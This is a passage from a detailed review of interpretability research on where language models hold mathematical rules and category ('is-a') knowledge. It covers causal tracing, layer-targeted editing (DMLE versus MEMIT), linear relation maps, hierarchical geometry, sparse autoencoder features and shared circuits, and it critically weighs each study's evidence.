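| Description | The geometric mean can be described as | taking the nth root of the product | the square root of the sum |
| Instance | The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is | 9 | for 16 and 9, √(16 + 9) = 5 |

The researchers did the usual three tracing runs, with noise on the name of the rule. They traced only MLP modules, so the results can't show whether attention matters more for one form than for another. Wang, Mao and colleagues had found that the importance of attention was the main difference between definitions and category membership.

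Each form has 1,000 traces, five for each of 200 prompts. The repeats average out some of the random noise but add no new rules or wordings, so the evidence is about as strong as 200 examples can make it.

In all four models, the effects were strongest at the last token of the rule's name, which is "mean" in the example. They peaked at these layers:

| Model | Layers in the model | Formula and description | Instance |
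|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | 3–5 | 12–14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3–5 | 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 7–9 | 15–16 |

The gap is wide and has the same direction in every model. Benz and colleagues found that rewording a single prompt can also move a peak a long way in GPT-2 XL, but such shifts are unlikely to line up by chance across 200 rules and four models. A systematic difference between the prompts is harder to rule out, because it would recur in every model.

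One such difference is that the answer "9" is a single token, while the other two answers have several. The researchers do not explain how they scored the longer answers. In the printed instance, the answer also appears in the prompt as the middle number, so a model could get it right by repeating that number.

The models may not have known all the answers, either. The researchers do not mention dropping rules that a model got wrong, and their total of 200 prompts repeated five times implies that they dropped none. Before editing, GPT-J completed one prompt for the geometric mean formula with "a x b", without the root. When it had to calculate the mean for 12 and 13, it multiplied them to get 156 and again did not take the root. For such rules, the trace measures changes in the probability of an answer that the model would not have given.

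### What the state at "mean" can contain

The description prompt and the instance prompt both begin with "The geometric mean", so the clean states and MLP outputs over these words are the same in both, as with the prompts about Victoria University Press. The two traces can differ only because the answers depend on different parts of those outputs.

The model also processes "mean" before it reaches 3, 9 and 27, so whatever the middle modules add at that word must concern geometric means in general. If the other instance prompts use the same word order, the "instance" trace locates information about the rule rather than about particular cases, and a model uses that information more for numerical questions than for descriptions.

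Word order is also a problem for Wang, Zhao and colleagues' suggested explanation that middle layers play a larger role in computation. The model can't start computing the answer at "mean", since the numbers come later. The middle layers might prepare something that the later computation needs, but the trace doesn't show that computation.

### Recalling a statement or computing a number

The result could still mean either that models store general and particular knowledge in different layers, or that they use different layers to recall a statement and to compute a number. The three forms can't distinguish between these explanations, because the general forms require a statement that the model may have memorised, while the particular form usually requires a calculation.

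Earlier work on GPT-J favours the second reading. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched single modules between questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" that differed only in their numbers. They then calculated how much of the total MLP effect, on a logarithmic scale, came from the upper half of the model at the last token:

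| Task | Share of the MLP effect |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic, with different numbers but the same result | 4.4% |
| Repeating a number from the prompt | 8.7% |
| Facts about entities | 4.2% |

The drop in the second row suggests that these modules, especially those at layers 19 and 20, produce the result of the calculation. Facts about entities depended instead on early MLP modules at the subject. GPT-J recalls that Paris is the capital of France through early modules, even though this is a particular fact and Wang, Zhao and colleagues found the peaks for general formulas there. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tried several sets of layers for editing ordinary facts in GPT-J and selected layers 2 to 4, the same range where formulas and descriptions peaked.

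Still, the second reading doesn't predict everything Wang, Zhao and colleagues found. When Stolfo and colleagues changed the operation instead of the numbers, for example from a sum to a product, the effect at the word for the operation was again in early MLP modules. "Geometric mean" also names an operation, but its effect peaked in the middle layers for numerical questions. Differences in method could matter here, since Stolfo and colleagues swapped words instead of adding noise and put two solved examples before each question to make sure GPT-J could do the task.

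In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) traced in more detail how a model gets from the general to the particular, by examining Llama 3 8B's state at the last token of short word problems. Attention brought the operation into that state at around layers 13 and 14 and the numbers at layers 15 and 16. MLP modules began to compute the answer at around layer 18.

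They tested this order by copying states between problems. Suppose one problem requires 5 + 3 and another requires 11 − 7. Copying the first problem's state into the second at layer 14 made 18, the sum of the second problem's numbers, a more likely answer. By layer 18, the copy carried over the first problem's answer, 8.

They also copied states from problems with letters instead of numbers. Copying a state from a problem whose answer was x − y into a problem that required 5 + 3 pushed the model towards answering 2. This worked at about the same layers, so the model seems to represent subtraction in a similar way whether it is writing an expression or calculating a number. The transfer would be surprising if models kept general and numerical versions of an operation separately. However, these problems involved only basic arithmetic, and the model inferred the operation from words such as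 "buys" instead of recalling it from a name.

Cheng and colleagues also found that when models didn't write out their reasoning, they made fewer errors setting up a calculation than carrying it out. The instance prompts are therefore probably harder than the other two, so difficulty may be another cause of the gap.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues cite *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) for the role of middle layers in numerical reasoning, but it fits only some of their results. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues disabled one layer at a time while models solved mathematical problems. The most important layers were 15 and 18 in Llama 3.1 8B, close to the instance peak in Llama 3 8B, but layer 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, about ten layers above the instance peak. Disabling the critical layers cut accuracy in mathematics by 60% to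 80%, while disabling any one layer cut accuracy on factual questions by at most 30%. These results are further evidence that calculation and recall depend on layers differently, but they don't show that calculation happens in the middle layers of every model.

A model can use different layers to recall the same fact, depending on how it uses that fact. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared direct questions, such as what the capital of Spain is, with questions that require the model to first identify the country, such as what the capital is of the country where Picasso held citizenship. For the indirect questions, GPT-J used MLP modules in layers 17 to 21 at the last token. They contrast this with earlier findings that direct questions rely on shallow modules at the subject. The fact about Spain is equally specific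 in both questions. A numerical question could work similarly, with the general rule as an unstated intermediate step.

How a model uses its knowledge explains the results better than how general the knowledge is. A direct test would vary the two separately. The answer to "The square root of 144 is" is a particular result that a model has probably memorised, while the answer to "The formula for the geometric mean of a and 4a is" is a general result, 2a, that it probably has to derive. If generality determines the layer, the peak should be in an early layer for the formula prompt and a middle layer for the square root prompt. If the layer depends instead on whether the model recalls or derives the answer, the order should reverse. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) uses a related control, in which paired prompts draw on the same facts about countries but one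 requires recall and the other several steps of inference.

### Editing the rule in two sets of layers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues used their traces to design an editing method, Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE). It builds on MEMIT but computes two updates:

$$\Delta W_{fd} = \arg\min_{W}\Big(\sum_{f}\lVert Wk_f-v_f\rVert^2+\sum_{d}\lVert Wk_d-v_d\rVert^2\Big)$$

$$\Delta W_i = \arg\min_{W}\sum_{i}\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2$$

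The letters f, d and i stand for formulas, descriptions and instances, and k and v stand for MEMIT's keys and values. The first update changes the early layers, and the second changes the middle layers. For the geometric mean, the first adds the formula √(a + b) and its description, and the second adds the instance in which 16 and 9 give 5.

Two of the measures specifically test the rule. *Rule understanding* measures whether the model gives the new rule consistently in all three forms, and *instance portability* measures whether it applies the rule to numbers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the answers. DMLE beat the best competing method by an average of 50.19 percentage points on rule understanding and 13.91 on instance portability.

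To find out where the gains came from, the researchers compared versions of the method on two models. The fixed layers are a single block of neighbouring layers, taken from the defaults of the toolkit *EasyEdit* (2023) (layers 4 to 8 for MEMIT on Llama 2 7B). The scores, with ordinary MEMIT added for comparison, are:

| Method | Layers | Qwen2 7B: instance portability | Qwen2 7B: rule understanding | Llama 3 8B: instance portability | Llama 3 8B: rule understanding |
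|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form edited independently | MEMIT's own | 39.92 | 19.63 | 26.58 | 12.38 |
| Separate updates for the three forms | fixed | 50.58 | 82.50 | 35.50 | 42.25 |
| One joint update | fixed | 51.42 | 84.25 | 37.25 | 43.00 |
| Separate updates for the three forms | form-specific | 63.92 | 84.88 | 40.42 | 44.25 |
| DMLE | form-specific | 64.58 | 87.63 | 41.21 | 45.88 |

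On Qwen2, DMLE scored 68 points higher than MEMIT on rule understanding. Almost 63 of those points came before the researchers changed the layers. Moving the separate updates to form-specific layers added only 2.38 points, which could easily be chance with 200 rules.

The first step is probably large because the methods received different information. The researchers edited each form (formula, description and example) separately with MEMIT and averaged the results, while the other versions apparently taught the model all three together. Teaching a model all three forms naturally helps when the test covers all three.

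MEMIT's low score suggests that an edit to one form of a rule rarely carries over to the others. But prompting also scored only 29.13 on Qwen2, so separate storage can't fully explain the result, just as it couldn't for edited definitions in Llama 2.

The choice of layers mattered much more for instance portability. Moving the updates to different layers raised it by 13.34 points on Qwen2, more than half of the total gain over MEMIT. On Llama 3, the same change added 4.92 points, about a third of the gain.

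### Explanations for the gain on numerical questions

One explanation is that the middle layers hold knowledge of instances, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose. Another is that editing the middle layers may help a model use the new rule in a calculation, even if the model doesn't store instances there. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues improved GPT-J's answers to indirect questions by editing the same fact in deeper layers as well as shallow ones.

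The gain might also come from splitting the edits between two sets of layers. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, found that MEMIT edits interfere when they share a subject, because one key then has to produce several values. With 100 edits about one person, MEMIT succeeded in 31% of cases on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 99% when the subjects were all different. The three forms of a rule also share a subject, so putting the instance edit in other layers would keep it from interfering with the other edits.

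Interference is probably not the main cause, however. The joint update avoids it by finding one value that serves all three forms, but this raised instance portability on Qwen2 by less than a point. The separate updates in fixed layers had also taught the edited statements in 97.17% of cases. Interference still can't be ruled out, because a single shared value may be more constrained than two values in different layers.

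Instance portability isn't a pure test of whether a model can apply a general rule to a particular case, either, because the edit includes a worked example. In the one case printed for the geometric mean, the new question uses 12 and 13, and the edited GPT-J correctly answers √(12 + 13) = 5. The example it had learned, √(16 + 9), also equals 5. The model did substitute the new numbers, but it could have copied the final answer from that example.

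The edits also affected other knowledge. After the same edit, GPT-J started writing about the geometric mean when asked about the arithmetic mean. Across the four models, DMLE scored between 34.38% and 52.08% for leaving unrelated answers unchanged, slightly better than MEMIT.

### Whether tracing found the right layers to edit

Hase and colleagues found that tracing is a poor guide to where individual facts are easy to edit. The experiment on Qwen2 suggests that tracing may still be useful for choosing layers for a whole type of question. This doesn't contradict their result, because the experiment uses average peaks over many rules. The choice of layers also made little difference to the basic success of the edits, which with separate updates was 97.17% in the fixed layers and 96.33% in the form-specific ones.

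The comparison also covers only two arrangements of layers. An obvious control would reverse the form-specific arrangement, with instances in the early layers and formulas and descriptions in the middle layers. If instance portability still rose, the gain would come from separating instances from formulas and descriptions, not from using the traced positions.

Editing at every depth and comparing the results with the traces would be better still. Park and Jo did this for facts about entities. In Dream, the correlation between the two was only 0.33, so they chose their own editing layers by measuring the success of edits directly. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) also selects layers without tracing, using gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in each layer.

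Tracing has shown a modest advantage in comparisons with other ways of choosing layers. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to Gemma 3 succeeded 95.22% of the time when made in layers chosen by tracing and 94.77% when made in the last three layers. On a stricter test of generalisation, the figures were 75.01% and 70.90%. Choosing layers separately for each input did slightly better than tracing on both measures.

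Both arrangements may have left out the best layer for Llama 3 8B. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, 2024) made 1,000 separate factual edits at each of the model's layers and got the best overall results at layer 1. That layer is well below the traced peak for formulas and descriptions, and below MEMIT's usual range. The low scores of both MEMIT and DMLE on this model could therefore reflect a poor choice of layers as much as any difficulty with rules.

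## How the is-a relation is encoded in a model's internal states

Researchers use tracing and editing to test where in a model category knowledge takes effect. They also study what form this knowledge has, such as which part of the model's internal state for Victoria University Press, if any, represents "publisher". Category knowledge here means knowing which categories named entities belong to (Toyota is a car company) and which categories kinds belong to (an owl is a bird).

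A model might encode the category "publisher" in three main ways. It might treat the category as one attribute among many, held in the state at the publisher's name and handled in the same way as the publisher's city. The states for all publishers might share a direction or subspace, a similar part that marks them as publishers. Or the model might store categories separately, in modules or connections that it doesn't use for other facts. The first two possibilities are compatible because an attribute can have its own direction, but the third conflicts with the first.

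### A linear map in two dimensions

Suppose that a model's state for a name had only two numbers, one for the kind of thing and one for its location:

| Name | State |
|---|---|
| Victoria University Press | (1, 0.8) |
| Faber and Faber | (1, −0.6) |
| The Danube | (−1, −0.3) |

Suppose also that the state for "publisher" is (2, 1) and the state for "river" is (−2, 1). A linear map multiplies the member's state s by a matrix and adds a constant to get the category's state o:

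$$o = Ws + b, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This map sends both presses to (2, 1) and the Danube to (−2, 1). It uses the first number and discards the location.

Running the map backwards turns "publisher" into the direction (1, 0) among the states for names, and "river" into (−1, 0). Subtracting the first direction from the state for Victoria University Press and adding the second gives (−1, 0.8), the state of a river in the same location. If a real model called the press a river after this change, that would show that the direction influences its answers and doesn't just correlate with the category.

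A second map could read the location from the second number, as the first picture predicts. But if the model looked up the category later in a separate store, and the state at the name didn't contain it, a map fitted on some names should fail on new ones. Real states have thousands of numbers, and the category may depend on a combination of many of them.

### Earlier maps for relations

Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced maps of this kind in 2023 for facts such as which instrument Miles Davis plays. They used a single linear map to roughly approximate everything the model's layers compute between the subject and the answer. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) followed the same procedure with eight examples for each of 47 relations, and in GPT-J the maps produced the right first token 41% of the time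 on average. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues inverted such maps to find directions for concepts, such as being a city in France.

Christ and colleagues also applied each map to the subjects of other relations. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were nearly interchangeable, with an accuracy of about 65%. The occupation map worked better on characteristics than the map fitted to characteristics did. Maps mostly failed when applied to a relation that had no property in common with their own. The researchers conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, rather than one specific relation.

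If category is another such property, a single map should recover the category of a press, a river or an athlete. Some of the overlap between maps was superficial, though. A map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because many adjectives begin with the same token as their superlatives.

### Maps for five hierarchies

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Masaki Sakata and colleagues extended these methods to whole hierarchies in four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3). They fitted 12 maps, one for each domain and each step up the hierarchy, using eight examples per map. They kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice test. They also tested the maps on branches not used for fitting, such as Asia and Africa after fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania.

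*Accuracy* is how often the direction that best matches a member's state belongs to the right category. The intervention test replaces the old category's direction with a new one, as in the two-dimensional example. At the last token of the name, in every layer, the researchers changed the state h to

$$h + \beta \lVert h \rVert (v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

where each v is a category's direction and β sets the strength of the change. The test succeeds if the new category becomes more probable than the old one. These are the results for two of the models (in per cent):

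| Domain | Example | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: intervention | Qwen3 14B: accuracy | Qwen3 14B: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | Lionel Messi, soccer player | 89 | 64 | 82 | 28 |
| Organisations | Toyota, automotive company | 93 | 57 | 85 | 58 |
| Organisms | Panther, Carnivora | 72 | 57 | 76 | 12 |
| Locations | Cairo, Egypt | 68 | 68 | 74 | 53 |
| Research topics | Information retrieval, information systems | 52 | 33 | 51 | 24 |
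| Average | | 75 | 56 | 74 | 35 |

The first two domains are the closest to the example of Victoria University Press and "publisher", whereas facts about locations are about individual entities. The same method recovered both kinds of knowledge, which favours the view that an entity's category is one attribute among many.

Directions learned by a standard classifier did worse, with 55% accuracy and 35% success in Llama 3.1 8B. Random directions of the same size almost never worked. But the successful interventions were not very precise, as they also spoiled 21% of the model's correct answers about members of a third category. The standard for success was also lenient, since the new category only had to become more probable than the old one. In a related set of edits, the new category ranked first among all the options in only 31% of cases, up from 1% before.

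In Qwen3 14B, the category is about as easy to read from the state as in Llama 3.1 8B, but the directions have much less influence on the answer. The model may rely on some other part of the state, or on more than a linear direction can capture.

### Layers, token positions and transfer

The maps take the state at the last token of the member's name to the average state over the category's tokens in a later layer. The layers that worked best on development data were 12 and 21 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 12 and 15 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, 20 and 27 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, and 25 and 28 of 40 in Qwen3 14B. Sakata and colleagues chose one pair of layers per model for all five domains, so their results can't show whether "Toyota is a car company" depends on different layers from "Cairo is in Egypt".

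The researchers could read the category from different layers than those where changing it worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, intervening only in layers 1 to 10 succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 4% for layers 12 to 21 and close to zero for layers 21 to 30. This is likely because the model has already passed much of the relevant information to later tokens by layer 12. In the main experiments, the list of possible answers came right after the name, so the information could have moved to the tokens in that list early.

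The model processed five solved examples and an instruction to choose a higher-level label before it reached the name, so its state at the name could reflect the question. In "Victoria University Press is a type of", by contrast, the name comes first. When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice format with plain sentences such as "Toyota is a", interventions in Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 80% of the time instead of 56%, but five examples still came first. Fitting the maps on names at the start of a text would show whether the category is present before anything indicates that it will be needed.

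Transfer between domains was uneven. A map fitted on one domain often still read categories fairly accurately in another, but interventions based on it worked much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Sakata and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own subspace. Their comparison of separate maps with a single map for everything makes this less clear:

| Model | One map for everything: accuracy | One map: intervention | Twelve maps: accuracy | Twelve maps: intervention |
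|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78 | 53 | 84 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 36 | 75 | 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75 | 48 | 81 | 47 |
| Qwen3 14B | 68 | 31 | 74 | 35 |

Only Llama 3.1 8B performed much worse when the domains shared a map. The two results can both be right, because the shared map was trained on examples from every domain and had enough dimensions for several subspaces. In Llama 3.1 8B, maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions out of 4,096. But a general "is-a" direction that works for athletes, companies and animals seems unlikely.

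The researchers also report that the subspaces have a similar internal shape, based on how the points in each one cluster as the distance between them grows. The five hierarchies resembled one another more than they resembled ordinary nouns from reviews and other texts. This is weak evidence about hierarchy because the processing alone could have made the hierarchies look alike. Their points were averaged and rescaled outputs of the maps, while the points for ordinary nouns were raw states.

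### When the parent changes, do the ancestors follow?

A model might store only that Tiberias is in Israel and infer the larger regions from that, or it might store Israel, Western Asia and Asia together. Sakata and colleagues tested this by changing only the direct parent and then asking about each ancestor separately. After they changed Tiberias's parent from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia.

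For locations whose ancestors should all change, the direct parent changed in 30% of cases, the next ancestor in 56% and the highest in 63%. If the model worked up the hierarchy one step at a time, the higher ancestors should not have changed more often than the parent they depended on. The direction for Morocco probably includes "in Africa" already, and that part may take effect even when the rest doesn't. This pattern is closer to storing several attributes together than to inferring them through a hierarchy. The result covers only locations, so it may not hold for "soccer player" and "athlete".

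Most edits that should have changed an answer in Llama 3.1 8B left the model's top choice the same. Across all five domains, 35% of the required changes succeeded, and the top choice stayed the same in 86% of the failures.

### Sparse features for broader and narrower terms

Diera and Scherp used their probes for word relations in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to examine whether a relation depends on a few parts of the state or on many. Given the state for a sentence like "The word dog relates to animal", a probe predicts whether the two words are synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, or whether the first is a narrower or broader term than the second.

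They combined the probes with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's state as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary, here of 32,768. The hope is that each feature has a simpler meaning than a single neuron does. For each relation, Diera and Scherp picked the features with the most weight in the probe, 256 of them in Llama 3.1 and 296 in the smaller models. They then did two tests:

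- Adding the features to sentences about unrelated words shows whether they are sufficient for the probe to report the relation.
- Removing them from sentences that do express the relation shows whether they are necessary.

The results for Llama 3.1 were:

| Relation | Shift towards the relation when added | Correct predictions lost when removed (share of all examples) | Change in the probe's margin when removed |
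|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 69% | 35% | −0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 75% | 41% | −0.94 |

The margin is the probe's score for the correct relation minus its highest score for any other relation, in standardised units. Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama 3.1 encodes hypernymy redundantly across many features, so enough of the signal remains when some are removed, while hyponymy depends on a small set. The causal evidence comes only from Llama 3.1, because adding features in GPT-2 changed at most 9% of predictions for any relation and the effects in Pythia were unstable.

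The margins support this conclusion much better than the lost predictions do, since 35% and 41% are close. The probe was also better at recognising hyponymy before any features were removed, so it had more correct predictions to lose. Because the researchers removed the same number of features for each relation, they didn't directly measure how many each one needs. Removing features in steps until the probe fails would measure that number.

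It is also unclear which word came first in the pairs labelled hypernymy. The description of the dataset gives "dog" followed by "animal" as an example, but a later test of word order gives "animal" followed by "dog". Hypernymy and hyponymy are the same is-a relation with the words in opposite orders, so the asymmetry may be an effect of word order. If the model had represented direction cleanly, the probe should have been just as accurate after the researchers swapped the words and the labels. In Llama 3.1, its accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for hypernymy pairs and from 89% to 65% for hyponymy pairs.

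These effects are all on the probe's predictions. Diera and Scherp acknowledge that they did not test whether the features change what Llama 3.1 writes. The study therefore provides evidence of a shared but diffuse signal for the is-a relation, but it does not show that the model uses this signal to answer questions about categories.

### Right angles between categories

In 2025, Kiho Park and colleagues proposed a geometric structure for category hierarchies in *unembeddings*, the vectors a model uses to score each word of its vocabulary when it predicts the next token. In their account, the vector for a narrower category is the vector for the broader one plus a refinement at right angles to it. For example, if "animal" is (2, 0), "bird" could be (2, 1) and "fish" (2, −1). Moving from "bird" to "fish" then changes the second number but not the first, which represents "animal".

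One test of how a model encodes the is-a relation measures the cosine of the angle between the parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's. The cosine is 0 when the two are at right angles, and it was close to 0 for true parent-child pairs in Gemma 2B.

The form doesn't seem to hold everywhere. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied a version of the method to internal states for mathematical concepts in two models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B. The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true pairs and −0.70 for unrelated concepts. If the parent and child vectors have equal length, a value of −0.67 means the cosine between them is only about 0.1. So the vector for a mathematical concept was nearly as unrelated to its parent's vector as to a random concept's.

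The is-a relation could also take a form other than a right angle. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) treats concepts as half-spaces, the regions on one side of a boundary, and defines when one concept includes another by projecting between them. Inclusion, unlike closeness, has a direction, since every publisher is a company but not every company is a publisher. This form also builds categories out of attributes, which makes the first two pictures harder to tell apart.

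### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that the geometry has a much simpler origin. Words that are close in a hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text. "Tree" and "plant" appear together more often than "tree" and "organism". For each pair of words, they measured

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

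where P with two subscripts is the probability of finding both words close together in Wikipedia, and P with one subscript is the frequency of a single word. The value is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. On average, it fell roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet.

Word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector, in effect keeps the strongest patterns in this table of values. An example table for four words could have invented values of 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for flower with tree and for bird with fish, and 0.1 for every plant with every animal. A pattern assigns a number to each word, and its strength (its eigenvalue) is the factor by which the table multiplies it.

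| Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

After a pattern common to all four words, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and weaker ones make the finer splits. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any regular binary tree if the values are positive and fall with distance. They found the same order in word2vec vectors and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, where it was much stronger than after they shuffled the words.

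They also repeated Park and colleagues' test on artificial vectors made only from the fitted fall-off with distance, and these gave nearly right angles too. This shows that near-right angles can arise without a special mechanism for categories. It is not an independent discovery of the hierarchy from text, because the vectors had the WordNet tree built into them.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found that a word's direct hypernym, such as "building" for "gym", was easier to identify from models' states than a remote one, such as "object". The paper proposes that this is because a word and its direct hypernym appear in similar contexts, while very general words appear almost anywhere.

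Word2vec has this geometry even though it has no layers, no attention and nowhere to store categories separately from words. Finding the geometry in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model stores categories separately. It doesn't rule out a separate store either, because a model could have the geometry in its word vectors and still use dedicated modules to answer questions about categories.

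The account also explains less about a model's internal states than about its output vectors. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the match with the predicted patterns was much weaker, though still above chance. Those tests used single words with no context, and the theory leaves out words with several meanings. Co-occurrence is also symmetric, so it can't by itself indicate which of "bird" and "animal" is the category. Something else, such as how general each word is, has to do that.

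### Neurons shared by "dog" and "animal"

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for hierarchy in single neurons. They called a neuron an *expert* on a concept if its activity alone separated sentences containing the concept from other sentences well enough. They took ten broad concepts, each with four narrower ones. For each broad concept, they found the neurons that were experts on all four narrower concepts and counted how many were also experts on the broad one.

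In Pythia 12B, 42% of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts on "animal". Across the ten groups, the share ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. The share was below 15% when the researchers matched broad concepts with the wrong narrower ones. Smaller Pythia models showed a similar pattern. Most experts were in MLP modules. They were generally more numerous in deeper layers, although the most specialised ones were more common in earlier layers.

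The overlap is consistent with a shared subspace, but co-occurrence could also produce it. Another language model wrote the sentences, and sentences about animals are likely to mention dogs and cats. A neuron that responds to the topic of pets would then count as an expert on animals, dogs and cats. Narrower concepts, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle", also shared more experts with each other than with "vehicle", as similarity would predict.

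The measure also can't show how many neurons respond to "animal" but to none of the narrower concepts, because it starts from neurons that those concepts share. The percentage would therefore not reveal a separate set of neurons for broad categories. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test whether changing the neurons' activity affects the model's answers.

### Attribute, shared direction or separate store

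The most direct evidence on whether models store the two kinds of knowledge separately comes from GPT-2 small, an older and smaller model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, searched it for *circuits*, small sets of modules and connections that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. One task tested category membership, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems". Another tested one type of fact about individual entities, such as completing "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania".

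The researchers tested each circuit by giving the model a prompt and replacing all activity outside the circuit with activity from a different prompt, such as one about cars. For each task, they used the smallest circuit they found that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. Of all the modules in either circuit, 58% were in both. The connections between modules overlapped much less.

They also ran each circuit on the other task. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, where the capital circuit itself scores 1. The capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. So GPT-2 small doesn't keep the two kinds of knowledge in entirely separate modules, but the capital circuit is not enough for categories.

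The 0.61 may overstate how much they share. The category circuit was much larger than the others, and it also worked moderately well on grammatical agreement and gender stereotypes, which have little to do with categories. The task was also hard for GPT-2 small, and the researchers kept only the 198 prompts on which it did reasonably well. A harder task may need a larger circuit, whatever kind of knowledge it involves.

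The studies bear on the three pictures as follows:

| Study | One attribute among many | Shared direction or subspace | Separate store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | Supports it for properties in general | Supports it, for broad properties | Not tested |
| Sakata and colleagues | Supports it: one method recovers categories and locations | Supports it, mostly within a domain | Not tested |
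| Diera and Scherp | Not tested | Weak support, on the probe only | Weak evidence against special layers |
| Nava and Wyart | Not tested | Supports it for output vectors | Shows that the geometry doesn't require one |
| Fedzechkina and colleagues | Not tested | Weak support, from correlations | Can't rule it out |
| Hanna and colleagues | Partial support: many shared modules | Not tested | Evidence against complete separation |

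The second picture has the most support, in the modest form that members of a category share part of their states within a domain. The learned subspace for property inheritance is further evidence for it, although that subspace mixed category with similarity. The first picture is plausible and fits the finding that a name's state is enriched with words like "device" for the iPod, but nobody has compared a category with another attribute of the same entities in this way. No study here supports a fully separate store, and only Hanna and colleagues tested for one at all directly.

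Researchers could make the missing comparison by fitting one map from publishers' names to their categories and another from the same names to their cities, choosing the best layer for each map independently. They could then shift the model's representation of Victoria University Press towards "river" and ask the model where the press is. If both maps worked best from about the same layer and the answer was still "Wellington", the category would look like one attribute among many. If the category map needed a different layer or token, or worked only after the model had processed "is a type of", the case that models handle categories separately would be much stronger.
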